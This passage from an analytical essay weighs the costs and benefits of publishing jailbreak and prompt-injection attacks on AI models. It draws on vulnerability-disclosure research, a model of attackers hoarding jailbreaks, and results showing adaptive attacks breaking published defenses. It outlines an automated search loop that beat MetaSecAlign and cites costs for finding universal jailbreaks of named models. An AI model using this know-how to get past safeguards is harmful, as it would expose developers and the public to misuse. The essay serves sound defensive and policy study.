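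| Can attackers use it? | Easily, once working exploit code is public | Easily with a finished prompt, less easily with a description | The same, and no provider is watching |
| Who can work on a fix? | The vendor, and anyone if the code is open | Only the developer can retrain the model, but customers can add filters | Anyone can retrain their own copy |
| How good is the fix? | Usually complete | Often partial | Often partial |
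| Who gets the fix? | Everyone who installs it | Every user at once | Only people who choose to install it |

A hosted model does better than ordinary software on the last row and worse on the row above it. For example, when Anthropic fixed Claude Fable 5 with a classifier, no customer had to install anything.

Open-weight models do badly on the last row because, unlike with most software, the attacker may also be the person who decides whether to install the patch. A website owner wants a patch as protection from other people, but someone who downloads a model to misuse it has no reason to install a safer version. Publishing the attack still helps a business that runs the same model for its customers, since the business can add a filter.

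### Does disclosure make vendors act?

In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2006) measured how disclosure affects patching, using records of flaws from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a security information site. They estimated that disclosure made vendors 137% more likely to patch, and that instant disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. Vendors also patched severe flaws faster, which suggests that they respond to the potential harm as well as to embarrassment.

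These are good reasons to expect publicity to get jailbreaks fixed. A public deadline might have got Rich Barton-Cooper a real answer from xAI. However, Arora and colleagues studied historical records and didn't choose at random which flaws to disclose, so the disclosed flaws may have differed from the others in ways the analysis missed. The vendors were also reacting to news of a flaw, and the estimates don't separate the effect of exploit code from that of a description. If announcing Docket's 84% success rate would get the developer to act, the developer's slowness isn't a reason to post the forms.

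Arora and colleagues also found that vendors responded more slowly to flaws that CERT/CC had not handled. They suggest that CERT/CC had better lines of communication with vendors, or that vendors valued its analysis. CERT/CC may also have taken on the flaws that vendors would have fixed fastest anyway. But if its involvement did speed up responses, the clearinghouse that Barton-Cooper and Adam Gleave propose could achieve some of the same speedup with less publicity.

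### How long do flaws stay secret?

Evidence on rediscovery bears on the claim that determined attackers will find everything anyway. *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)*, an essay from 2026, cites an estimate by Ablon and Bogart for zero-day exploits, which are attacks on software flaws that the vendor doesn't know about. Half of them last about five years before someone discovers and discloses the flaw. If the risk of discovery were the same every year, the share lost each year would be

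$$1 - 2^{-1/5} \approx 0.13$$

So about 87% of these exploits would survive any given year. That is some evidence against the claim that withholding achieves nothing, and against Shevlane and Dafoe's view that attackers are likely to find software flaws independently.

The estimate may understate rediscovery, though. It counts a flaw as rediscovered only when someone discloses it, so it misses a second attacker who finds the flaw and says nothing. People who collect exploits also presumably prefer ones that are hard to find, which others would rediscover less often.

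Jailbreaks could be easier to rediscover than these exploits, because anyone who can write a prompt can look for one. But they could be harder to rediscover if the best ones depend on an idea like the one behind GCG.

### React2Shell

The React2Shell attacks of December 2025 show what can happen once exploit code is public. React2Shell is a flaw in React, a free programming library that many websites use. It let an attacker run code on an affected server by sending a single web request, without logging in. Meta disclosed the flaw on December 3, and a patch came out the same day.

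Attackers began targeting the React2Shell vulnerability before a working exploit was public. Cloudflare's *React2Shell and related RSC vulnerabilities threat brief* reports scanning and attempted attacks within hours of the disclosure. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *React2Shell Under Active Exploitation by China-Nexus Hackers*, Amazon's cloud division identified two groups linked to Chinese state interests among the attackers. Rapid7's *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)* (2025) records that people had already posted several supposed exploits, but nobody had verified that any of them worked. On the afternoon of December 4, US Eastern time, Rapid7 confirmed that a working exploit was public. Jones (2026), in *React2Shell Reflections*, says it appeared within 30 hours of the patch. The flaw's discoverer released another on December 5.

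JPCERT/CC's *Multiple Threat Actors Rapidly Exploit React2Shell* (2026), from Japan's center for responding to computer security incidents, describes a server on which someone installed cryptocurrency-mining software about nine hours after Rapid7's confirmation. Several more attackers followed over the next two days, and the server received suspicious requests from more than 100 internet addresses. The website had been defaced with a warning, in four languages, to install the patch, and the owner learned of the attacks only because a visitor reported the defacement.

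By December 8, Rapid7's honeypots, decoy servers that record attacks, had detected attempts to deliver malware using the technique from the December 4 exploit, so attackers clearly did use public code. But the attempts in the first hours came before any verified public exploit. Douglas McKee's column in SC Media links attacks on more than 50 organizations "within hours" to public code, and so oversimplifies the sequence.

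Most likely, well-resourced groups began on their own and the code then brought in many others, as the Goldilocks zone would predict, but one case can't establish this. The patch also showed attackers where the flaw was, and some of the later attackers might have built an exploit from it within a few days. The volume of traffic doesn't help much either. Cloudflare counted 582 million requests that matched its detection rules by December 11, but several of the most common senders identified themselves as security scanners, and some of those were probably defenders checking for the flaw.

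Most owners of vulnerable sites had to install the patch themselves, which gave attackers time. Cloudflare could block many attacks centrally, even for customers on its free plan, but still told customers to patch. Users of a hosted model would not have to install a fix, but they would be exposed until the developer made one.

### Can developers fix jailbreaks?

A useful fix for Docket has to cover forms that nobody has written yet.

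The most promising approach is for the developer to generate many more attacks in the style of a handful of successful ones and retrain a safeguard classifier on them, adding harmless requests so that the classifier doesn't learn to block every official form. Barton-Cooper and Gleave rely on this approach when they say that companies can fix jailbreaks quickly. Szczepaniak and colleagues' results with retrained detectors support it, at least for prompt injection.

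That evidence has limits. Szczepaniak and colleagues trained on the output of a full generator, which is much more than a few examples. A classifier that stops new Docket forms may miss the same request inside an invoice. The team behind the cipher attack still thinks some weaknesses are inherently hard to fix.

If defenders need only a few examples, a private report with five of the Docket forms would be enough, and publishing the rest a month later would cause little harm. Open-weight models are again the exception.

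### What Vassilev proved

*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) proves that no finite set of guardrails is safe from every prompt, which may seem to make defense hopeless. The proof starts from a policy that labels some prompts unacceptable. If prompts can be any length, putting a harmless sentence in front of a forbidden request makes a new, longer forbidden request, so there are infinitely many unacceptable prompts and no finite list can contain them all.

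A guardrail can use general rules instead of a list, so Vassilev adapts a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, the 1931 result that no finite set of mathematical rules can prove every mathematical truth. The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Choose a large number *n*, and consider the statement "every program that prints prompt *x* is longer than *n* bits". Only finitely many programs are that short, so the statement is true of infinitely many forbidden prompts.
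2. Suppose a checker could prove the statement for at least one of them. Someone could then write a program that searches through forbidden prompts and possible proofs until the checker accepts a proof, and prints that prompt.
3. The search program has to contain the number *n*, which takes about $\log_2 n$ bits, plus a fixed amount of code *c*. When *n* is large,

$$\log_2 n + c < n$$

4. So a program shorter than *n* prints the prompt, which contradicts what the checker proved. The checker therefore can't prove the statement for any such prompt, even though it is true of infinitely many.

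Vassilev concludes that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy, but the argument seems to have a gap. The checker fails to prove a fact about how long a program must be to print a prompt, which is different from failing to prove that the prompt is harmful. A filter can block a prompt without knowing anything about the programs that print it. A filter that blocks every prompt is also a finite guardrail, and no attack gets past it, so the conclusion can hold only for guardrails that let useful requests through.

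*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) considers a guardrail that decides whether an AI agent may run a program, and defines danger by what the program does. The guardrail is "sound" if it blocks every dangerous program and "complete" if it blocks only dangerous ones. No algorithm can be both. A developer can still choose which mistake to make more often, and most people would accept wrongly blocking some chemistry homework in order to block questions about nerve agents.

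Vassilev gives a separate proof for real systems, which limit the length of a prompt. With a limit, the number of prompts is finite, so a complete list of the bad ones exists in principle. But nobody could write it. If a model recognizes 100,000 different tokens, the number of possible prompts of exactly 1,000 tokens is

$$(10^5)^{1000} = 10^{5000}$$

Even if the theorem is right, Vassilev points out that it gives attackers no method for finding the prompt. Developers most need to know how long it would take to find a jailbreak, whether it would work on more than one request, and whether the answer would be useful, and the theorem doesn't establish any of these.

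*IEEE Security & Privacy* published Vassilev's article in May 2026. In NIST's announcement of it, Vassilev recommends constantly searching for new attacks, continuously updating the guardrails, and preparing to limit the damage when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make finding a new jailbreak take more resources than attackers have. Publication could help by giving developers attacks to fix, or hurt by giving attackers results that would otherwise take them considerable resources to find. The proof doesn't show which effect is larger.

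### Attackers who wait

Most of the evidence so far concerns attacks that people use as soon as they can. *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* considers an attacker who finds a jailbreak and keeps it secret until a more capable model comes out. Using the jailbreak now might expose it to the developer, and the attacker could do more with it on a later model. But the jailbreak might stop working in the meantime.

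The essay's model measures this with two numbers. The half-life *h* is the time in which a jailbreak has an even chance of ceasing to work. The doubling time *t* describes how quickly models become more capable. One unit is what the jailbreak would be worth today, and each doubling of capability adds another unit. An attacker who plans to wait *D* months can then expect

$$U(D) = 2^{-D/h}\left(1 + \frac{D}{t}\right)$$

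The first part is the chance that the jailbreak still works, and the second is what it would be worth if it did. The expected value is highest when one more month of waiting would add as much as it risks. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$1 + \frac{D}{t} = \frac{h}{t \ln 2}, \quad \text{so} \quad D^* = \frac{h}{\ln 2} - t$$

or no delay at all if that is negative. The essay takes *t* to be about 4.3 months, from the research group METR's measurements of how long a task AI models can complete.

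| Half-life of the jailbreak | Best delay | Chance it still works by then | Expected value, compared with using it today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Almost none | About 100% | 1.0 |
| 6 months | 4.4 months | 60% | 1.2 |
| 12 months | 13 months | 47% | 1.9 |
| 24 months | 30 months | 42% | 3.4 |

If the model is roughly right, the attacks developers see today are weaker than the ones attackers have, and current safeguards look more effective than they are.

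Publication can change this by shortening the half-life. Suppose that without publication a hoarded jailbreak has a half-life of 12 months, because of ordinary updates and private discoveries. Suppose also that researchers publish similar attacks, and that the resulting fixes would by themselves give it a half-life of 4 months. If these risks are independent, their rates add:

$$\frac{1}{h} = \frac{1}{12} + \frac{1}{4} = \frac{1}{3}$$

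Publication cuts the jailbreak's half-life to 3 months, so the attacker has almost no reason to wait. The jailbreak's expected value to the attacker drops from 1.9 to 1.0. The developer also sees the attack sooner, on a less capable model. This is a better argument for publication than the general claim that openness helps defenders, because it applies even to attackers who already have the jailbreak and learn nothing from the paper.

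Publishing a jailbreak can shorten the time that attackers' secret jailbreaks keep working, but only because developers fix the weakness. A private report would shorten it just as much if the developer acted on it. Publication does more than a private report when it pushes a slow developer to act or reaches other developers whose models have the same weakness. It has no effect on a secret jailbreak that works differently from the published one. An attacker who hears that a paper is coming may also use a secret jailbreak before the paper appears.

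### How far to trust the hoarding model

The best delay depends much more on the half-life than on the doubling time, *t*. For a half-life of 12 months, reducing *t* from 4.3 months to 3 would raise the best delay only from 13 months to about 14. Each extra month of half-life adds about 1.4 months of waiting. With the five-year figure for software exploits, the best delay would be almost seven years, and few attackers would plan that far ahead based on a forecast of AI progress.

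The results are also sensitive to the assumption that each doubling adds one unit of value. The essay admits this could be wrong in either direction. If the value itself doubled each time, the expected value would be

$$2^{D/t - D/h}$$

With a 12-month half-life and a 4.3-month doubling time, the jailbreak's expected value keeps growing, so the attacker should wait forever. That can't be right, but it shows that the exact figure of 13 months is unreliable. If the value of misuse levels off, because a slightly better model doesn't improve a phishing scam, attackers should use the jailbreak much sooner.

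Many attackers are also impatient. If a criminal facing a 12-month half-life values money a year from now half as much as money today, the effect is the same as cutting the half-life to 6 months, and the best delay falls from 13 months to about 4. Hoarding is more plausible for governments and other well-funded groups, which the essay also considers the most likely hoarders.

The model assumes that using a jailbreak, like publishing it, tends to get it fixed. Someone who can use one quietly, a few times a month, loses little by starting now. If the developer ignores reports, neither use nor publication shortens the jailbreak's half-life much. The reasoning is also different for a particular downloaded AI model, because nobody can patch the copy and it never becomes more capable. An attacker then gains nothing by waiting unless the jailbreak will also work on a later model.

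### What data would settle the question

The half-life is the most important number in the hoarding model, and nobody seems to have published a good estimate of it for jailbreaks. Developers could provide one without revealing any prompts by rerunning every reported jailbreak each month, together with reworded versions, and publishing the share that still works. They should report results for published and unpublished attacks separately, since the difference is the closest thing to an estimate of publication's effect.

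Even then, researchers may choose to publish the attacks that are easiest to fix. A clearinghouse could avoid this problem by choosing at random between embargoes of 30 and 120 days when it has no strong reason to prefer either. It could then compare how quickly developers fixed the two groups of jailbreaks and how often people tried to use them. Potent attacks on open-weight models should stay out of the experiment, because nobody can patch the copies already in circulation, however long the embargo lasts.

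Counting attempts at misuse is harder than timing fixes. In *Impact of Vulnerability Disclosure and Patch Availability*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2004) set out to measure how disclosure affects both attackers and vendors, and a study of jailbreaks would need to do the same. After a paper appears, a developer usually gets better at recognizing the attack, so recorded attempts could jump even if actual attempts didn't. The developer would therefore also have to run the improved detector on conversations from before publication. If attempts were already common, the paper gave attackers little help. If there were almost none before the code came out and hundreds the week after, supporters of full release would find it hard to argue that attackers would have found the method anyway.

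## Whether honest testing of defenses needs public attack code

Some people use published attacks only to test safeguards. A hospital choosing between two chatbots wants to know whose safeguards work, and a researcher with a new filter wants to know whether it does anything. Neither can find out unless someone attacks the chatbots or the filter. Supporters of full release argue that if researchers don't share working attacks, developers will test their defenses against weak ones and overstate the protection those defenses provide.

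It is easy to see how this could happen. Suppose an author tests a filter on *n* requests with a set *A* of attacks, and $s(a,x)$ is 1 if attack *a* gets a harmful answer to request *x* and 0 if it doesn't. A misuser can pick whichever attack works on each request, so the success rate that matters is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{x}\max_{a \in A} s(a,x)$$

Leaving an attack out of *A* can lower this number but never raise it. In the invented Docket example, suppose official forms get past a new filter for 50 of 100 requests, and invoices for the other 50. An author who tests only forms reports a 50% success rate, but a misuser with both gets all 100 answers.

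### The record with image classifiers

Researchers faced this problem years earlier with programs that label images. An adversarial example is an image altered too slightly for a person to notice, but enough to make the program mislabel it. A white-box attacker usually finds one by following the gradient, which gives the direction in which small changes to the pixels most increase the program's error. Researchers score a defense by the share of images the program still labels correctly under attack.

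In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defenses from that year's ICLR conference that were said to withstand white-box attacks. Seven of them made the gradient useless, for example by adding randomness, so the standard attack failed to find adversarial examples that still existed. The researchers found ways to estimate a usable gradient, and broke six of the seven completely and the other partly.

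One of the six, thermometer encoding, turned the brightness of each pixel into a row of ones and zeros. The paper introducing it combined the encoding with adversarial training, in which a model learns from attacked images, and reported 80% accuracy under attack. Athalye and colleagues reduced that to 30%. Adversarial training alone kept about 50%, so adding the encoding had made the model easier to fool. This went unnoticed because the model had been trained and tested against the same weak attack. Another defense relied on random changes, and its paper had dismissed a stronger attack as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues attacked the full range of those changes and reduced the defense's accuracy from 32.8% to zero.

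The team released code for its attacks, and testing habits improved quickly. Almost no defense papers used adaptive attacks in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got past all 13 of the recent defenses they chose from leading conferences. The accuracy of one defense, k-Winners-Take-All, fell from a claimed 50.0% to 0.16%.

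Tramèr and colleagues found that researchers proposing a defense often tested it with an attack that had broken an earlier one, without adapting the attack, even though the tools for a better test already existed. They suspected that earlier attack papers were partly to blame, because those papers presented the final attack without explaining how it was developed. Their own paper therefore describes their work on each defense from the first reading onward, including tests that failed. They also released their code, but their diagnosis suggests that people hadn't learned to test properly from code alone, and that having it may even have made it easier to skip proper testing.

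Croce and Hein (2020) tried to make good testing depend less on the tester's skill. Their *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* introduced AutoAttack, a public suite of four attacks with fixed settings. It counts an image as broken if any of the four succeeds. Individual attacks sometimes failed badly on some models, but at least one always worked well.

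AutoAttack became a common test. *RobustBench* (2020), a public leaderboard, uses it to score defended models, and *VanillaBench* (2026) still calls RobustBench the most widely used standardized benchmark. By 2022 the leaderboard included more than 120 models. According to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), it lists each model's best known accuracy beside its AutoAttack score, so it can also reflect a tailored attack that lowers accuracy further.

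AutoAttack is probably the best evidence for public attack code, because an author who has to report an AutoAttack score can't choose a weaker test. But publishing that code carried very little risk, since hardly anyone can do harm by making a research model mislabel a small image. An equivalent suite for chatbots would be riskier to publish because it would be a collection of working jailbreaks.

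### Shared prompts for chatbots

Two benchmarks from 2024 gave researchers common material for testing chatbots. HarmBench, by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues, supplies harmful requests and a trained classifier that judges the answers. JailbreakBench, by Patrick Chao and colleagues, has 100 harmful requests and also distributes ready-made attack strings. These include strings from GCG, a random search, an archive of handwritten jailbreaks, and PAIR, a program that uses one language model to write jailbreaks for another.

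Stored attack strings let researchers compare defenses with little effort, because every defense faces the same prompts. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) used them for this reason in *DoubtProbe*. Their defense breaks a request into parts, rebuilds it from those parts, and looks for anything missing, since a disguised request often loses something in the process. A second check examines the original request directly.

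The stored strings varied widely in strength. Against Qwen2.5-72B, an open-weight model, with no defense, the handwritten jailbreaks never worked, the GCG strings worked 7% of the time, PAIR's strings 45%, and the random-search strings 83%. Blocking the handwritten jailbreaks therefore adds no protection on this model, because they already fail. Some public strings still work, which makes them useful for testing and also useful to anyone who has downloaded the model.

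When tested on stored attack strings, DoubtProbe stopped all the random-search strings and cut PAIR's success rate to 4.9%. Yin and colleagues then ran three published attack programs directly against the defended system, so that each could revise its prompts based on the system's responses. PAIR now succeeded on 10 of 100 requests, and the best of the three programs succeeded on 22, which showed that the stored strings had missed much of the weakness. Public code made this better test possible. However, none of the programs was designed around DoubtProbe's two checks, so a tailored attack might well succeed more than 22% of the time.

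### Twelve defenses under stronger attack

Nasr and colleagues think language-model defenses are tested less well today than image-model defenses were a decade ago. Most researchers either reuse old prompts or run a generic attack program with little compute. *The Attacker Moves Second* reports tests of eight prompt-injection defenses on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in which an AI agent reads messages and documents that may contain planted instructions. The table compares AgentDojo's own fixed attack with the team's adaptive search. It also gives the share of ordinary tasks the agent still completed, because a defense that stops the agent from working isn't much use.

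| Defense | What it does | Fixed attack succeeds | Adaptive search succeeds | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | Marks which text the model should trust | 28% | 99% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | 21% | 95% | 73% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model to ignore planted instructions | 5% | 96% | 73% |
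| Protect AI | Screens text with a separate model | 15% | 90% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | Screens text with a separate model | 26% | 94% | 72% |
| PIGuard | Screens text with a separate model | 0% | 71% | 39% |
| Model Armor | Screens text with a commercial Google product | 28% | 90% | 59% |
| MELON | Runs the agent twice and compares its actions | 0% | 89% | 58% |

MetaSecAlign is itself a model, while the other rows use Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. PIGuard resisted the attacks best, but with it the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks as with no defense.

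Nasr and colleagues tested the other four defenses on different tasks, using a language model that learned by trial and error to write attacks. Its attacks succeeded 98% of the time against RPO, which adds a protective prompt, and every time against Circuit Breakers and StruQ, which retrain the model. The fourth defense, Data Sentinel, gives a detector model a secret word to repeat and treats the input as hostile if the detector fails to repeat it. The Data Sentinel paper had reported almost no missed attacks, but Nasr and colleagues got past the check and redirected the model to a different task with over 80% accuracy, about what they would expect from an undefended model.

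### How MetaSecAlign went from 2% to 96%

MetaSecAlign is a version of the open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B. Its developers trained it on examples of prompt injection and reported that AgentDojo's fixed attack succeeded 2% of the time. Nasr and colleagues ran the same kind of attack on 80 AgentDojo scenarios and it succeeded 5% of the time, so the original figure was roughly right for that kind of attack.

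The adaptive search worked like this:

1. The program starts with a pool of candidate texts to plant in a document.
2. A language model reads some earlier attempts, along with how the agent reacted to each, and writes new versions.
3. The program plants each new version and runs the agent.
4. A second language model scores the result from 1 to 10, so that the search can build on near misses.
5. The program stores the most promising texts and repeats the process, up to a limit of 800 queries.

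The search succeeded in about 77 of the 80 scenarios (96%). When it succeeded, it typically needed 37 queries, compared with 14 for the ordinary Llama model. The training made attacks somewhat harder, which might stop a casual attacker but not one who can run an automated program for a few hours.

An author could have reasonably tried to avoid this mistake and still made it. The fixed attack succeeds 35% of the time on the undefended Llama model, so it can work, and a drop from 35% to 5% looks like real protection, which it is against that attack. The result for OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini is even more misleading. The fixed attack never worked on that model, even with no defense in place, so any defense tested with it would have got a perfect score. The adaptive search succeeded 75% of the time.

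### What human attackers added

The team also held an online contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants typed in text for the agent to read, watched what it did, and tried again. They didn't know the names of the models or that a defense might be present. At least one person beat every challenge.

On the 29 scenarios that both groups tried, the contestants together succeeded on all of them and the search program on 69%. This comparison favors the humans because it counts a success by any of possibly several hundred people, but gives the program only a single run. Of the three people who tried all 29 scenarios, the best scored 75% and the other two scored below the program.

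Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because each defense needs its own. Nasr and colleagues' results soften that conclusion, since one general program, given feedback from the defended system, would have exposed weaknesses in most of these defenses. But the program failed in almost a third of the scenarios that people solved, so an author who finds no attack with such a program still hasn't shown that the defense works.

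### Was a lack of public code the problem?

Public attacks were available for testing these 12 defenses. Anyone could download GCG's code from July 2023 onward, and Data Sentinel tested its defense with GCG and with some adaptive attacks based on rules of thumb. Both kinds of test missed the weakness that Nasr and colleagues' attack exposed. A lack of working attacks therefore does not explain the poor testing in this case.

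Nasr and colleagues also built their search largely from tools not made for attacks, basing it on OpenEvolve, an open-source program that improves text or computer code through repeated changes. For the four defenses on other tasks, they gave the attacking model the methods section of each defense's paper. They say that they aren't proposing a fundamentally new attack and that existing ideas are enough when applied carefully. The researchers who developed the defenses could have done much of this themselves.

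Researchers may have lacked a reason to test their own defenses thoroughly. Someone who has spent a year on a defense gains little by spending another month breaking it, and reviewers can't easily tell a half-hearted attack from a serious one. A public adaptive attack program that reviewers expected everyone to run would help, as AutoAttack did for image models. Nobody has yet made one for language models that deserves the same trust. Nasr and colleagues call their automated methods promising but less reliable than the best image attacks.

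If there were a standard suite of attacks, researchers would start designing defenses to beat it. Thermometer encoding did well against the attack it had been trained on but badly against the next one. Nasr and colleagues argue that researchers should treat success against automated attacks as necessary but not sufficient, and shouldn't make those attacks a target. That is sensible, but researchers tend to treat any leaderboard score as a target. RobustBench's extra column for the best known result seems a better safeguard, since it gives outsiders a reason to keep attacking a defense after it has passed the standard suite.

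Public code would also help some testers more than others. Nasr and colleagues' trial-and-error attacker started from a private model with no safety training, which most university groups can't get, though people at large laboratories can. For small groups to run equally good tests, someone would have to release a capable attacking model, and misusers would get it too.

### A defense paper that released its attackers

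Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026) released their attack code with *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*. They compared two ways of training a model to treat a disguised request like its plain version. BCT trains the model to give the same answer to both, while ACT trains the model's internal activity on both to match just before it starts to answer.

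The team trained a separate small language model to attack each defended model. The attacker for prompt injection wrote about 19,200 attempts during training and got a reward whenever the target followed the planted instructions. Attacks on targets without a defense succeeded almost every time.

Testing only with fixed attacks would have led the team to recommend the wrong defense for at least one model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. One set of fixed attacks succeeded 4.4% of the time with BCT and 29.6% with ACT, while the trained attacker succeeded 57.4% of the time with BCT and 37.0% with ACT. The two tests used different tasks, which may account for some of the change.

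Shah and colleagues justify the release in an impact statement, saying that other researchers need the attackers to evaluate the defenses transparently. They add that the attackers target particular defended models and didn't readily transfer to leading commercial ones in their experiments, and that other papers have already described stronger attacks on those commercial models. They concede that someone could use the attackers as a starting point, but don't think the attackers offer much new to people who would misuse them.

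These reasons are more convincing for one attacker than for the other. The prompt-injection attacker learned to make a model begin its answer with the word "Hacked!", which is harmless in itself. The jailbreak attacker learned to get answers to harmful requests, so its output is closer to what someone misusing a model would want. The statement discusses the two together.

With the trained attackers, a skeptic can check the 57.4% and 37.0% figures directly. But an author with a different defense would have to train a new attacker, and for that the description of the training matters more than the finished model. Shah and colleagues, for example, started from a published attack framework called AutoInject but had trouble reproducing its results with the gibberish strings in its published examples. They rewrote the examples in ordinary language and kept most of the rest of the framework.

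### Can the tests be private?

Government institutes and vetted companies can test a defense without publishing their attacks, as FAR.AI did for its leaderboard. Like a private test set, this keeps dangerous prompts out of circulation, but outsiders have to trust the tester's result.

The need for public attack code depends on whether the attack worked. A tester who breaks a product can prove it by letting the developer reproduce the attack, as the UK AI Security Institute did. Before submitting their paper, Tramèr and colleagues contacted the groups behind all 13 defenses they tested and offered to share code or adversarial examples. All but one agreed that the attacks worked, and the other didn't reply. None of these checks required public code, although Tramèr and colleagues later released theirs.

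A private test that finds nothing is much harder to trust. Nobody outside can tell whether the defense was strong or the attack was weak, and the company paying for the test usually has little reason to ask. The tester can show that the attack isn't completely ineffective by demonstrating that it works on another model. FAR.AI's toolkit found no universal jailbreak of Claude Fable 5, but it found many for Grok 4.5, so the toolkit clearly worked. However, an attack can pass this check and still be too weak to test a defense well. The fixed attack used on MetaSecAlign worked on the ordinary Llama model, but its failure on MetaSecAlign revealed very little about whether a determined attacker would succeed.

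A second private team with its own methods would give more assurance. So would a contest like Nasr and colleagues', in which anyone can attack the defense but the organizers don't have to publish the winning prompts. Nasr and colleagues urge authors to release their defenses' code and offer a simple way to enter prompts, so that other people can easily attack the defenses. The image researchers also depended on access to defense code, which all 13 groups in the 2020 study had released or provided on request.

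### What a tester needs

Much of what goes into an honest test can therefore be public without handing anyone a jailbreak for a commercial product.

| Ingredient | What it is for | Does it need to be public? |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the defense | Lets outsiders attack it and adapt to it | Yes, as code or at least as a service people can query |
| The attack algorithm | Lets other testers adapt it to new defenses | Usually, in enough detail to rebuild it |
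| The judge and its instructions | Makes "success" mean the same thing in each test | Yes |
| The budget | Shows how hard the tester tried | Yes, but only the number of queries and the computing time |
| Ordinary, harmless requests | Exposes a defense that works by refusing everything | Yes |
| Strings that beat a research model | Let readers check a reported figure | Often, especially if the goal is harmless |
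| Strings that work on a deployed product | Prove that the product is vulnerable | No, if the developer or an independent tester can confirm it |

How a defense handles harmless requests also matters. In Yin and colleagues' tests, a defense called SmoothLLM let through only 0.4% of attacks but refused about 96% of harmless requests.

The last two rows are easier to separate for prompt injection, where a tester can ask the agent to send a pointless email, than for jailbreaks, where a tester has to ask for something harmful to find out whether the model will provide it. Attack strings that work on an open-weight research model may also work on a commercial one.

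The algorithm is the difficult case. Someone testing a new filter against Docket needs the program that drafts and improves the forms, but doesn't need the 84 forms that work on the commercial assistant. However, the same program can produce 84 new ones if someone runs it against the assistant instead of the filter. Publishing only a written description slows that down, though by less now that AI agents can turn attack papers into working code. It also slows honest testers, who may give up and use an old file of prompts.

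## How much published attacks add to misuse

A public attack program that helps an honest tester can also help someone who wants a harmful answer. Counting the people who misuse it would overstate the harm, because some of them would have found the same help elsewhere. Marginal uplift is the difference between two worlds that are alike except for the release:

$$U = H_{\text{release}} - H_{\text{no release}}$$

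Here *H* is the harm that people do with the help of AI models over some period. Nobody can observe both worlds, so at least one of the two terms is always an estimate.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose 1,000 people a year want detailed help with the type of weapon in the Docket tests, and 90% of them already have another way to get it. Of the remaining 100, 30% hear about the Docket code and manage to run it. The assistant's developer catches 40% of those before they learn anything useful. The release then gives harmful help to

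$$1{,}000 \times (1 - 0.90) \times 0.30 \times (1 - 0.40) = 18$$

people who would otherwise have gone without. The table shows how that result changes when one number is slightly wrong.

| Number in the example | People helped if it is 5 points lower | People helped if it is 5 points higher |
|---|---|---|
| Share with another route (90%) | 27 | 9 |
| Share of the rest who can use the release (30%) | 15 | 21 |
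| Share the developer catches (40%) | 19.5 | 16.5 |
| People who want the help (1,000, changed by 5%) | 17.1 | 18.9 |

The uplift estimate depends most on the share of misusers who have another route, because it counts only those without one. The calculation puts the people without another route at 10% of the total. If 99% of misusers had another route instead of 90%, that 10% would fall to 1%, and the estimated uplift would be a tenth as large.

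The release could also reduce misuse. If it led the developer to make a fix that closed the existing route for 30 of the other 900 people, 12 fewer people would get harmful help overall. Some of the answers the 18 received will also be wrong, and some of those people won't be able to act on the correct ones.

### Other routes to the same help

Someone who can't get past a commercial model's safeguards can download an open-weight model and remove its refusals. The Indian Express describes a method called Heretic that does this with very little effort. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, said that this was very complicated a year earlier and "now you can just do it from your phone."

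FAR.AI took a similar route in its own research. Timm and colleagues had a jailbroken DeepSeek-V4-Pro write most of the several hundred harmful requests they needed to test safeguards. They also used its answers to work out what a harmful answer to each request should contain. A misuser who runs such a model on their own computer has no provider monitoring them, so developers catch none of this misuse.

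Some commercial models are also easy to use this way. FAR.AI took most of its techniques from public sources. Timm and colleagues found universal jailbreaks of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in 18 of 1,000 random combinations of techniques and in 231 of 500 that an expert put together. Someone trying random combinations from the toolkit would find one about once in 56 tries for Gemini and once in 16 for Grok 4.5. The estimated cost of finding one for Gemini was $278. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) puts the cost at $14,000 or more for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, since the team never found one for either model.

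These figures probably understate how weak Grok and Gemini are. In a check against human reviewers, the automated scoring missed about 24% of real jailbreaks and counted about 2% of failed attempts as successes. The team also left out attacks that adapt to the target's replies, which tend to be stronger. However, the cost estimates leave out the work of building the toolkit.

Many people may not need a jailbreak technique. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared novices who had language models with novices who had only the internet. Despite the safeguards, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting information with both legitimate and harmful uses. That doesn't mean they could have got instructions for a weapon, since a good safeguard deliberately allows much of this information.

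For the best-defended models, known attacks are becoming less useful. 0DIN, a program that pays researchers for jailbreaks, runs its catalog against each new model. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reports that 130 of the catalog's jailbreaks worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The last figure is a minimum because Anthropic suspended Fable 5 before testing finished. 0DIN also promotes a scanner for this kind of test, and Hall doesn't explain what counted as success or how many of the jailbreaks were public. But the decline fits FAR.AI's results. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak of Fable 5, which is consistent with 0DIN's 11 because a jailbreak can work without being universal.

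The share of misusers who have another route therefore depends on what they want. Most probably care about the answer, not which model gives it. A new jailbreak of Fable 5 helps someone who can already jailbreak Grok only to the extent that Fable 5's answers are better.

### Known cases of misuse

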